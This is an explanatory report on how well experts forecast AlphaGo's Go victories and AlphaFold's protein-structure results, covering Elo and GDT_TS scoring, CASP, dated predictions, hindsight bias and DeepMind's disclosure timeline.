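# Who was surprised by AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and what the forecast misses show

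## How surprise, Go strength and protein accuracy are measured

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London laboratory DeepMind, won a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who held 18 international titles. Programs had long since passed the best humans at chess, but the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo had reached only the level of strong amateurs. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, puts the figure for Go at about 250.

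A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Research groups test their methods for computing these shapes in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind trial held every two years. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (30 November 2020) announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the test proteins.

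AlphaGo and AlphaFold both have a reputation for having come early. Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo's first win over a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". In DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan wrote that the protein result had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Neither sentence names anyone who had made such a prediction, which leaves open who expected these results and when they thought they would come.

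### What counts as a forecast miss

The size of a miss can be measured only if the forecaster named an event that others can check, gave it a date or a probability, and provably did so beforehand. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on protein structure prediction, came close to meeting these conditions in December 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he wrote that average accuracy might reach about 85 on CASP's 100-point scale in four years if the recent trend continued, but that he saw no real reason to believe it would. The peer-reviewed version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), gives about five years. This kind of forecast, which extends a measured rate of past progress, is called trend extrapolation. His included a measure, a date and a condition, so anyone can work out how many years off it was.

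It includes no probability, however, and neither does Lee Sedol's forecast of his own match. According to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, he at first expected to win in a "landslide". The event and date are clear, but "landslide" could mean a 90 per cent chance of winning or a 99.9 per cent chance. His loss is weak evidence of bad judgement if he gave it one chance in ten, since such events happen now and then, but much stronger evidence if he gave it one chance in a thousand.

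People's later recollections of what they expected are weaker evidence, because knowing the outcome changes how they remember their expectations. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. AlQuraishi's writing contains a mild example. In 2018 he called the first AlphaFold's result "an anomalous leap" and reported that most academics he spoke to at the meeting were asking what had just happened. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), after the second and much larger jump, he described the 2018 result as within the usual expectations of academic progress, though at a faster pace. The two descriptions are compatible, since he had put the gain at about twice the normal rate, but a reader who saw only the later one would think the field had taken the 2018 result calmly. Memory can also exaggerate surprise, because a celebrated result makes a better story if nobody expected it. The newsletter Dynamically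 Typed reported that AlQuraishi had not expected AlphaFold 2's results until much later. That is compatible with his four-year figure, given how much he doubted the trend, but only the four-year figure is on record from before the event.

Claims about what "experts" or "the field" thought are weaker still. Readers have no forecast to look up, and whoever makes the claim chooses which experts to count. A developer also benefits if its result seems early. Ramakrishnan was not a DeepMind employee, but DeepMind chose to print his sentence, which is a guess about what people *would have* predicted if asked, and perhaps nobody had asked them. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, wrote that no one was prepared for AlphaFold 2. They had served as assessors in the test and had no product to promote, so they lacked a developer's incentive, but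 the other problems remain. These claims may still be true. Dated forecasts can mislead too, because a writer can quote the gloomiest of fifty, and one expert's forecast is evidence about that expert. A statement about the whole field needs a survey, or at least a set of forecasts gathered before the outcome was known.

This report compares outside experts, who have relevant expertise but no access to the developer's unpublished results, with insiders, who work at the developing laboratory and can see its unpublished results and plans. Outside experts' forecasts stay on record in papers, interviews and blog posts, but insiders mostly describe their expectations after a success. Laboratories also have little reason to publicise failed projects that their staff had been confident about. Comparing an outsider's dated forecast with an insider's recollection therefore overstates the insider's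 foresight.

Measuring surprise is further complicated by the disclosure lag, the time between a developer knowing of a result and the public or a government hearing of it. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. DeepMind's Aja Huang told a mailing list of Go programmers about it on 27 January 2016, in a message that Persson (2016) quoted in his reply. An outsider who predicted in December 2015 that no program would beat a professional for ten years was already wrong without knowing it.

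Warning time is the interval between when credible evidence reaches people who could respond and when the capability is in use. It differs from disclosure lag, because a laboratory that announces and releases a system on the day it finishes has no disclosure lag but gives no warning. People can also get warning from public data on a trend before any laboratory has a result to disclose.

### Go ranks, handicap stones and Elo

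*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gave the human range as 30 kyu (a beginner) through 7 dan to at least 9 dan professional. Kyu numbers go down as a player improves. The rank after 1 kyu is 1 dan, and dan numbers go up with skill. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, so "5 dan" is ambiguous unless the scale is given.

A handicap stone is a free move for the weaker player at the start of the game. Amateur grades are based on handicaps. A 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games, so one grade is worth roughly one stone. Professional grades do not depend on handicaps, and the nine grades divide a narrow band of very strong players, so they are closer together than amateur grades. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on the website computer-go.info, uses a rule of thumb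 that one professional grade equals a third of a stone and a professional 1 dan equals an amateur of 6⅓ dan. By that rule, the eight steps from professional 1 dan to 9 dan add up to 2⅔ stones, less than three amateur grades.

Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan and Lee Sedol a 9 dan, so by the same rule they were only 2⅓ stones apart. The true gap was probably larger, because the scale stops at 9 dan and the world's best players are well above an ordinary 9 dan.

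Handicap games can also measure programs far too weak for an even game. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom the site counts as amateur 6 dan, each gave the leading program, Handtalk, 11 stones. One won and two lost. By the site's reckoning, a 6 dan who gives 11 stones plays at about 6 kyu, so Handtalk was somewhere near that rank. The site notes that such data have weaknesses because the human ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably, and the hardware ranged from two-core laptops at a 2014 event to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips behind AlphaGo in October 2015.

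An Elo rating is a finer instrument. It is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect 0.5. For a 200-point lead, 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. Draws hardly occur in Go under modern rules, so the player with the 200-point lead should win about 76 per cent of games. Silver and colleagues equated a 230-point lead, or 79 per cent, with roughly one amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server. Other bodies calibrate differently (the European Go Federation allots 100 points to a grade and adjusts the formula to suit), so a figure in points is meaningless without its scale.

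The formula also shows how little a short match can establish. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent has about a 25% chance of winning all five games (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25), while a player facing an equal has a 1 in 32 chance. AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui is therefore good evidence that it was the stronger player, but poor evidence of how much stronger.

Playing more games improves the estimate of a program's strength, up to a point. In DeepMind's internal tournament, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other programs, which is so close to a perfect score that the size of its lead is again hard to estimate. DeepMind therefore gave the other programs four handicap stones, and AlphaGo still won 77 per cent of those games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs. Even so, most of this evidence came from games between programs at about five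 seconds a move, and Silver and colleagues described the correspondence between their Elo scale and human ranks as approximate.

### Protein structures, CASP and GDT_TS

Predicting a protein's structure means computing the positions of its atoms from the order of its amino acids, usually with the help of databases of known sequences and structures. The prediction is of a shape the protein already has, which laboratories can measure by X-ray crystallography and other methods, though one structure may take years. Trying every possible shape is hopeless because a typical protein has about 10³⁰⁰ of them, as the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated.

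CASP began in 1994 in response to doubts about reported progress in protein structure prediction. Lupas and colleagues recount that the early 1990s brought reports of rapid advance which real applications did not bear out. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure, a problem much like the one with recollected forecasts. CASP's organisers therefore collect proteins whose structures experimenters have not published, and in some cases have not finished solving, and release only the sequences. Participants usually have three weeks to return their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours, according to the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Independent assessors, who see group numbers instead of names, then compare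 the models with the experimental structures. The organisers also sort the targets by difficulty. The easiest have a known relative that can serve as a template, and the hardest, called free modelling targets, have no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

In August 2020 the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas's laboratory could check for cheating with a membrane protein. It had held X-ray data on the protein for almost a decade without working out the structure, so nobody could have copied the answer. With group 427's model, the laboratory solved the structure readily.

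CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Software lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can, then checks one reference atom (the alpha carbon) in each residue, a residue being one amino acid in the chain. It counts the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and an atom is one or a few ångströms across. Suppose 60 per cent of the residues lie within 1 ångström, 75 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and 98 per cent within 8. Then

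$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{60 + 75 + 90 + 98}{4} = 80.75$$

The counts are cumulative, so a residue within 1 ångström is included in all four percentages, and one that is 3 ångströms off is included in two. A residue more than 8 ångströms off is included in none, and the score does not depend on how much further off it is. A single badly placed loop therefore cannot ruin the score of an otherwise good model, though it can ruin an average of squared errors.

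Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scores. A score around 20 means a largely random model. Around 50, the overall fold is right, meaning the chain takes roughly the correct path through space. Around 70, the path is accurate both overall and locally, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. At 90, Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the typical error at about 1.5 ångströms, and CASP's organisers consider the remaining differences about as large as experimental error would produce. Lupas and colleagues set the bar for experimental accuracy higher, at 95. A score of 100 is hardly attainable, because the measured structure also contains errors.

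AlQuraishi pointed out that the score measures gross topology, and that a prediction can fit well overall but still be wrong in the small region where a drug would bind. On GDT_HA, a stricter version with cutoffs half as wide, the field in 2018 looked much further from a solution.

Forecasts of when the problem would be "solved" therefore depend heavily on the threshold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged in retrospect that the best models of 2018 had already solved the problem as classically defined for most targets, since they had the fold right. AlQuraishi, who wanted a mean of about 85, wrote at the time that it was not solved. A threshold of 90 moves the date to 2020. AlQuraishi was extrapolating a mean over free-modelling targets, while DeepMind's headline figure of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2 was a median over all targets, including easy ones, so the difference between the two figures is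 not the size of his miss.

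## What people outside DeepMind predicted about Go

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Go was the best-known board game that computers still played badly. A New York Times reporter asked Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast in Princeton, how long that would last. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," Hut said, and perhaps longer. He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could overtake every existing program within a few months. The reporter wrote to him again in 2016 for a column that the Deccan Herald reprinted, and Hut conceded he had been "way off". A hundred years from his prediction would be 2097, 81 years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Smithsonian Magazine called the win "a hundred years or so ahead of schedule", overlooking the 19 years that had already passed.

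Hut knew Go but did not write Go programs. In the same year Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a 1 kyu player, thought their answers were too optimistic. According to computer-go.info, he wondered whether people would be so optimistic with money at stake, and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. Tromp won the bet in late 2010, the American Go E-Journal reported, but the program Zen beat him by three games to one in a rematch in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* describes that result as shocking to a player of similar strength.

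The history of game programs offered other reasons to distrust forecasts of rapid progress. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess in ten years, but it took forty. David Levy, who had been betting on computer chess since 1968, correctly predicted that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. By his own account in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he then told people that world-champion strength would take until about 2035, which was 19 years too late.

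### Hsu's plan of 2007

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, gave a much shorter timeline and explained his reasoning. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years using brute-force search, the method that had worked for chess. A brute-force program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth and scores the final positions. Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately.

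Go has about 200 choices a turn, so 12 moves lead to 200¹², or about 4 × 10²⁷, positions. Hsu proposed to reduce this number with two techniques from chess. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a move once another is provably better. Null-move pruning abandons a line of play if the player would still be comfortably ahead after passing a turn. He estimated that together they reduce the effective number of choices a turn to about its fourth root, which leaves (200^¼)¹² = 200³, or 8 million, positions. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, so the hardware of 1997 was already fast enough to search 12 moves deep.

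Scoring the positions was harder. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but a Go program has to work out which stones will survive. Hsu thought that scoring one position might require examining between 1,000 and 1,000,000 more. He expected faster hardware to make this possible. Chips had become about 100 times faster than the whole of Deep Blue, running 480 of them in parallel would add another factor of 100, and ten more years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) would add a third factor of 100. Together, these gains would produce a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which could handle an evaluation that took a million times as much computation.

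Hsu said "within" ten years, so his deadline was October 2017. AlphaGo met it with 19 months to spare, but Hsu's plan contributed little to that result. AlphaGo used neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search, and Hsu had speculated that Monte Carlo techniques "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans. A Monte Carlo program avoids the evaluation problem by playing random legal moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends, recording who won, and repeating this many times. The share of wins becomes the position's value, and the program devotes more of its later trials to moves that look promising.

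By 2007 this method was already changing the field. According to the website computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, but began to help again after 2006, when programmers adopted a form of Monte Carlo search. Hsu deserves some credit for expecting more computing power to matter. His predicted date was close, but this is weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster because the argument behind it failed.

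### The show of hands in June 2012

One embarrassing story about Go forecasts comes from the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012. At one panel, the question of when computers would beat humans at Go went first to Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, and then to the audience. People raised their hands for 90 years and then for shorter periods, down to ten. When the moderator asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one man stood up and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later. The association gives the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and 33 winners were due to attend the celebration, so the story is easily told as one in which all the world's leading computer scientists except one were wrong.

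The video recording supports a weaker conclusion. Thompson began with an anecdote about a computer chess championship around 1980, where participants had to say when a program would beat the world champion. He recalled that everyone but him had been far too optimistic. His own forecast had reportedly been 2011, which was 14 years too late, but the audience heard a warning against optimism from a man with great authority on the subject. They then had to state their own views in public, starting from the longest period on offer. Both the warning and the order of the options would have pushed their answers towards later dates.

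A more serious problem is that nobody settled whether "90 years" meant *within* 90 years or *about* 90 years from now. Under the first reading, anyone who raised a hand at 50 should already have raised it at 90. New hands did go up at 50, which suggests that some people were giving a best guess, while others were probably giving an upper limit. The confusion matters most for the ten-year question, when a fair number of people raised their hands. They were right if they meant "within ten years", but six years late if they meant "about ten years", or 2022. The final question, "less than ten years", only makes sense as a separate option under the second reading, and people who had just answered "within ten" may have lowered their hands because they thought it meant a much shorter time.

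Many in the audience never raised a hand. Some may have thought that computers would not master Go for a century, and others may not have wanted to guess. The recording gives no count of the laureates in the room or of their votes. Few of them worked on games, and winning a Turing Award for cryptography does not qualify someone to forecast Go. The man who stood up said that the problem would be "solved" in less than ten years and mentioned progress in the computer analysis of facial expressions. The word "solved" makes his prediction less clear, because researchers call a game solved when a program plays it perfectly, which no program does in Go. But his reason was a good one, because recognising patterns in images turned out to be close to what Go programs had been missing.

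The audience was probably too pessimistic, since its laughter at "less than ten years" suggests it thought that unlikely. But its error can't be measured in years, because the question was ambiguous and there was no count of the show of hands.

### Stones per year

The Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita made a better forecast in 2011. He extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would become superhuman in 2015, which was one year too early. Miles Brundage, who studied the forecasting of AI progress, describes this forecast in his 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*.

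The method needs only two numbers, the gap between the best program and the best human, measured in handicap stones, and the number of stones that programs gain each year:

$$\text{years to parity} = \frac{\text{gap in stones}}{\text{stones gained per year}}$$

In June 2012, Zen19, a version of Zen, was ranked 5 dan on the KGS server. On the scale that computer-go.info uses, a 9 dan professional equals an amateur 9 dan, which is four stones above Zen19. The best players are somewhat stronger than an ordinary 9 dan, so they were more than four stones ahead, but probably less than five. This estimate fits a game from that March, in which Zen, given a four-stone handicap, beat one of the world's leading professionals. If programs gained one stone a year, they would close a gap of just under five stones around 2017. Ranking systems differ enough to change the estimated gap by a stone or two,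 and therefore the date by a year or two.

Grace (2013) concluded in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. One of her sources was the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000 and offered prizes to programs that could beat strong young players at smaller and smaller handicaps. The programs gained slightly less than a stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three-year period. A second source was Zen19's rating on KGS, which rose by close to one dan a year. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* shows slightly faster progress, with Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, a gain of four grades in three years.

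The gap between strong amateurs and professionals was easier to misjudge than the rate of progress. Professional grades are only about a third of a stone apart, but a forecaster who did not know this might count each as a full stone. Zen19 would then need 1⅓ stones to reach professional 1 dan and eight more to reach 9 dan, 9⅓ in all. At the same rate of one stone a year, that gives 2021, close to the decade that people later cited. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about Go, told Wired in 2014 that people who knew how strong professionals were doubted that computers would ever reach that level. Knowing the game well may have made the remaining distance look larger, because the differences between top players matter so much to those who follow them.

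Forecasters could also pick a rate that was too low. In 2008 the program MoGo beat the 8 dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, and one of its programmers mentioned that with double the computing power it won 63 per cent of games against the same program at the original power. An observer converted this into half a stone per doubling, so a full stone would take two doublings, or about four years of Moore's law. That rate, a quarter of a stone a year, leaves out all improvement in software, to which Grace attributed around half of the progress. The table shows the number of years to parity, counted from June 2012, for each combination.

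| Assumed gap | ¼ stone a year (hardware alone) | 1 stone a year (Grace's trend) | 1⅓ stones a year (Zen, 2009–2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stones | 16 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 5 stones | 20 years | 5 years | 3¾ years |
| 9⅓ stones | 37 years | 9⅓ years | 7 years |

The match against Lee Sedol came three years and nine months after June 2012. It would be unfair to blame forecasters in 2012 for not choosing the right cell, because we now know which gap and rate to use and they did not. At least one person, Yamashita, chose well beforehand, though he was partly lucky, because the trend he was extending soon faltered.

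### Coulom's ten years

In May 2014 Wired published an article on computer Go by Alan Levinovitz, which the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes at length. Levinovitz asked Rémi Coulom, the author of the program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a professional without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied. "But I do not like to make predictions." AlphaGo did this in October 2015, about eight and a half years earlier than Coulom's estimate, and its win over Lee Sedol came about eight years earlier than the estimate.

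Zen had needed a four-stone handicap against a top professional in March 2012, and two years later four stones was still the usual handicap for a program against a professional. Coulom's estimate of ten years to close that gap implies a gain of 0.4 stones a year, well under half the long-run rate but faster than recent progress. Brundage also noted a slowdown in these years and thought that Yamashita would have revised his date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Coulom therefore seems to have given weight to the latest data, though the thirty-year trend came closer to the truth. Levinovitz wrote that even ten years might prove too optimistic.

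Other experts were less pessimistic. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, and his colleagues Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto acknowledged that progress in Go had slowed but believed that programs would eventually match the best humans. According to a note at the end, Schaeffer thought that programs might well defeat the top players "soon", though a decade earlier he had not expected to live to see it. "Soon" is too vague to score, but he had clearly changed his mind before AlphaGo became public.

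The slowdown ended when programmers turned to neural networks. In December 2014, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained an eight-layer network on records of professional games. Without searching ahead, it won 86 per cent of its games against GNU Go, an older program that did search. MIT Technology Review reported in a headline that month that such networks looked set to thrash the best human players. GNU Go was far from the strongest program of the day, so the network was still well short of that level, but the result was public, and anyone who had forecast a ten-year wait could have revised the forecast.

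At an AI conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling gave it "a maximum of five years", or until early 2020, and the win came little more than a year later. Brundage also recalled that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic, and that experts on game AI at a gathering around that time had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another organisation could speed up progress. These recollections date from after the Fan Hui match, when people had reason to remember being optimistic, so they are weaker evidence than Coulom's printed statement. The experts' view is the most interesting of them because it depended on whether an organisation made such an effort. As Grace had noted, most Go programs were the work of one or two people or a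 university group, so the trend in their progress could not be used to predict what a large company would do if it took an interest.

### January 2016 and the bets on Lee Sedol

After the announcement of the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016, several people outside DeepMind described it as unexpected. Francesca Rossi of IBM told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher and co-founder of the institute, said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. Conn (2016) reported both remarks in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*. David Fotland, who had been writing Go programs for decades, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

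Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, said Go players expected computers to reach professional level, but "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so". Manning had refereed the Fan Hui match and admitted that he had expected Fan to win. He gave this account more than three months after learning the result, but it is still useful because he knew the community well and included his own error.

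These reactions are recollections, so the same people's forecasts for the March match are better evidence, since they were made before anyone knew the result. Schaeffer said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he would put his money on the human, comparing AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience. He reasoned from chess, where Deep Blue's line of machines began to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. He said AlphaGo might succeed "within a year or two", so he was wrong about the match but not far off on the date. Fotland also expected Lee to win, but thought the program's strength would shock him.

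Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, noted that the world's best player was considerably stronger than Fan Hui. But because Fan had not won a single formal game, Russell could not predict with confidence that human supremacy would last much longer. He made no forecast for the match itself. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, thought superhuman play was now quite likely within reach. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, was the only one of these commentators to give a number. She had been shocked that anyone would challenge Lee Sedol, but after learning more about AlphaGo, she gave each side a 50 per cent chance.

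Lee Sedol himself was more confident. The Future of Life Institute relayed press reports that he first predicted a 5–0 win and lowered this to 4–1 after he learned how AlphaGo worked. The second forecast can be turned into a rough probability. A player who expects to win four games out of five has about an 80 per cent chance in each. If the games are independent, the chance of losing at least three of the five is

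$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

or about 6 per cent. The chance of losing four or more, as he did, is about 0.7 per cent. Lee may not have meant his prediction so exactly, and a player who is unsure of the opponent's strength should allow for a worse result than this sum does. But after the first game he told reporters, as The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* quoted him, "I never thought I would lose". He had seen the games against Fan Hui, but those were five months old, and he had no way of seeing how much the program had improved since.

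Brundage tried to estimate AlphaGo's improvement from outside DeepMind. DeepMind's paper reported how AlphaGo's Elo rating rose with more graphics chips, at two seconds a move. Brundage extended the curve to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, closer to the match conditions, and got around 3,500 points, roughly Lee's level. Going from two seconds to five minutes takes a little over seven doublings, and the strongest version tested was already well over 3,000, so each doubling had to add less than 70 points. That was a modest assumption, since Grace had found gains of about 100 points per doubling in older programs, although the gains shrank as the programs got stronger. Brundage warned that the relation might not hold at higher levels. He also expected DeepMind to improve the program itself, and noted how confident its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, appeared. Before the first game,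 he published his conclusion that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

Schaeffer and Fotland knew far more about programming Go than Brundage did, and they had access to the same paper. Brundage's advantage was using the paper's measurements to make a forecast, while Schaeffer relied on an analogy with chess.

### Whether experts said ten years

By the time of the match, people commonly said that experts had expected a ten-year wait. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said in 2016 that experts had thought a win over a top professional was ten years away, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. DeepMind's paper gave the estimate as "at least a decade", and Conn wrote that most AI researchers had expected to wait close to a decade.

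An early version of this account appeared in 2014, when Big Think summarised Levinovitz's article and told its readers that "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out". Levinovitz had quoted one programmer, who said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. Big Think turned him into several experts, changed "maybe" to "at least", and left out his caveat. The later statements may not derive from this one, since Manning and Krakovna had their own knowledge of what colleagues thought, but none of them included a count of how many experts held the view. Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go. He wrote that claims of a long wait arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls".

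His own counterexamples are also selective. Bowling, Yamashita and a handful of optimists on Twitter do not show that most experts expected an early win, and the surprise of people such as Rossi and Fotland seems real. "Experts said ten years" therefore fairly describes a common feeling, especially among Go players, but it is a poor summary of the forecasts. Among the experts who named a period in 2014 or early 2015, Coulom said about ten years and Bowling said at most five. Hsu had also said ten years, but he said it in 2007, when that forecast was nearly right.

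Judged by the measured trend, AlphaGo was less surprising than the slogan or the headlines suggested. Brundage reported that in January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range on KGS after its author added neural networks, and that Facebook's program had climbed two or three grades in a few months to a solid 5 dan. The best humans were two to three stones stronger than 7 dan. At the old rate of one stone a year, public programs would have caught up with them in 2018 or early 2019, so AlphaGo was two to three years ahead of the public programs.

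## What DeepMind expected about Go and when it told others

Outsiders followed the progress of the public Go programs, while DeepMind's staff could also follow their own. Some of what they expected was recorded before the match with Lee Sedol, in a research paper, one listener's account of a talk, and an interview. The dates of these sources show how much of it an outsider could have known.

| Date | Event | Could outsiders know? |
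|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Two groups, one of them at DeepMind and Toronto, publish neural networks that predict expert moves | Yes |
| About 19 February 2015 | DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tells a Cambridge audience that Go will be solved, in AI terms, by about 2016 | Yes, from a post on a Go forum |
| 31 August 2015 | Facebook opens its program Darkforest to players on the KGS server | Yes |
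| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 | No |
| 21 October 2015 | Hassabis hints at "quite a big surprise" | Only the hint |
| 11 November 2015 | The journal Nature receives DeepMind's paper | No |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces the result | Yes |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Yes |

### The two networks of December 2014

Both groups trained a convolutional neural network to predict a strong human player's next move. The network treats the board as a 19-by-19 image. Each layer passes small grids of adjustable weights over the previous layer's output, so early layers can detect local patterns of stones and later layers can combine them into larger shapes. The last layer gives a probability for every point on the board. For each position from a human game, the training program compares these probabilities with the move the player chose and adjusts the weights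 slightly to raise that move's probability. After millions of positions, the researchers test the network on games not used in training.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained their eight-layer network in about four days on a single graphics card. It correctly predicted 41.1 per cent of the moves in professional games and 44.4 per cent of those in games between strong players on KGS. It beat GNU Go and won 12 to 14 per cent of its games against Fuego, a program that used Monte Carlo search. They estimated its rank at about 4 or 5 kyu, four or five grades below 1 dan. They called building such a network into a full Go program the most obvious next step, and thought the combination had strong potential to surpass the programs of the day.

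The other group had a larger network and more computing power. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used a 12-layer network and 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games. Chris Maddison was at the University of Toronto, while Aja Huang and David Silver worked at DeepMind. Their network predicted 55 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for some of the strongest existing programs. Huang, a 6 dan amateur, tried the same task on a sample of positions and scored 52 per cent, plus or minus six percentage points.

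A program can guess all the routine moves correctly and still lose by missing two decisive ones, so Maddison and colleagues tested networks of different sizes against GNU Go. A small three-layer network that guessed moves with 37.5 per cent accuracy won 3.4 per cent of its games. A wider one with 48 per cent accuracy won 62 per cent, and the 12-layer network won 97 per cent. Networks that guessed more accurately won more games, and bigger networks were still improving. The largest networks also did about as well on new games as on the ones they had trained on, which the researchers took as a sign that further gains were possible.

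The network's limits were plain against stronger programs. It won 47 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest free program, when Pachi simulated 10,000 games before each move, but only 11 per cent when Pachi simulated 100,000. The network sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would live or die. Monte Carlo search is good at this, so the group made a first attempt to combine it with the network. The combined program beat the network alone in 87 per cent of games, a gain of some 330 Elo points. The group predicted that this line of work would lead to "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible" as graphics chips improved.

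This prediction included no date or level of play, so nobody could score it. But DeepMind's staff had published the direction of their research, and evidence that it was working, ten months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

### A forecast in Cambridge

Hassabis gave a date two months later, in a talk in Cambridge. Charles Matthews reported the talk the next day in *Go and AI*, a post on the forum Life in 19x19. According to Matthews, Hassabis announced that Go would be a solved problem, "in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016". DeepMind apparently had a machine of about Matthews's own level, British 3 dan, and had not built it by refining the methods that Go programmers were used to. The post is undated in the copy of the thread, but one of the replies was edited on 20 February 2015, so the talk took place on 19 February at the latest.

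Several people who replied did not believe it. A contributor called palapiku had read Maddison's paper and objected that the 55 per cent figure meant little unless you knew how bad the other 45 per cent of the moves were. He also pointed out that the network had matched Monte Carlo programs only when those programs were running well below full strength. Both criticisms were fair. He still thought the work might be a significant breakthrough, though "probably not by 2016". RobertJasiek wrote more bluntly that he would be "more than surprised" to see a computer stronger than the strongest human in 2016, and that anyone who made such statements did not know what he was talking about.

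Part of the argument was about the word "solved". John Fairbairn had no idea what the announcement meant, though he knew all the words in it, and he asked whether chess would then be solved tomorrow. RobertJasiek took "solved" to mean knowing and explaining every correct move. He expected even a weaker kind of solution, a single correct line of play, to take about 400 years with existing techniques. Polama suggested the category "press release solved", meaning that a program plays the game well, and said that any solution by 2016 would be of that kind. This was the most useful reading, and Hassabis was right in that sense, since AlphaGo beat Lee about 13 months after the talk.

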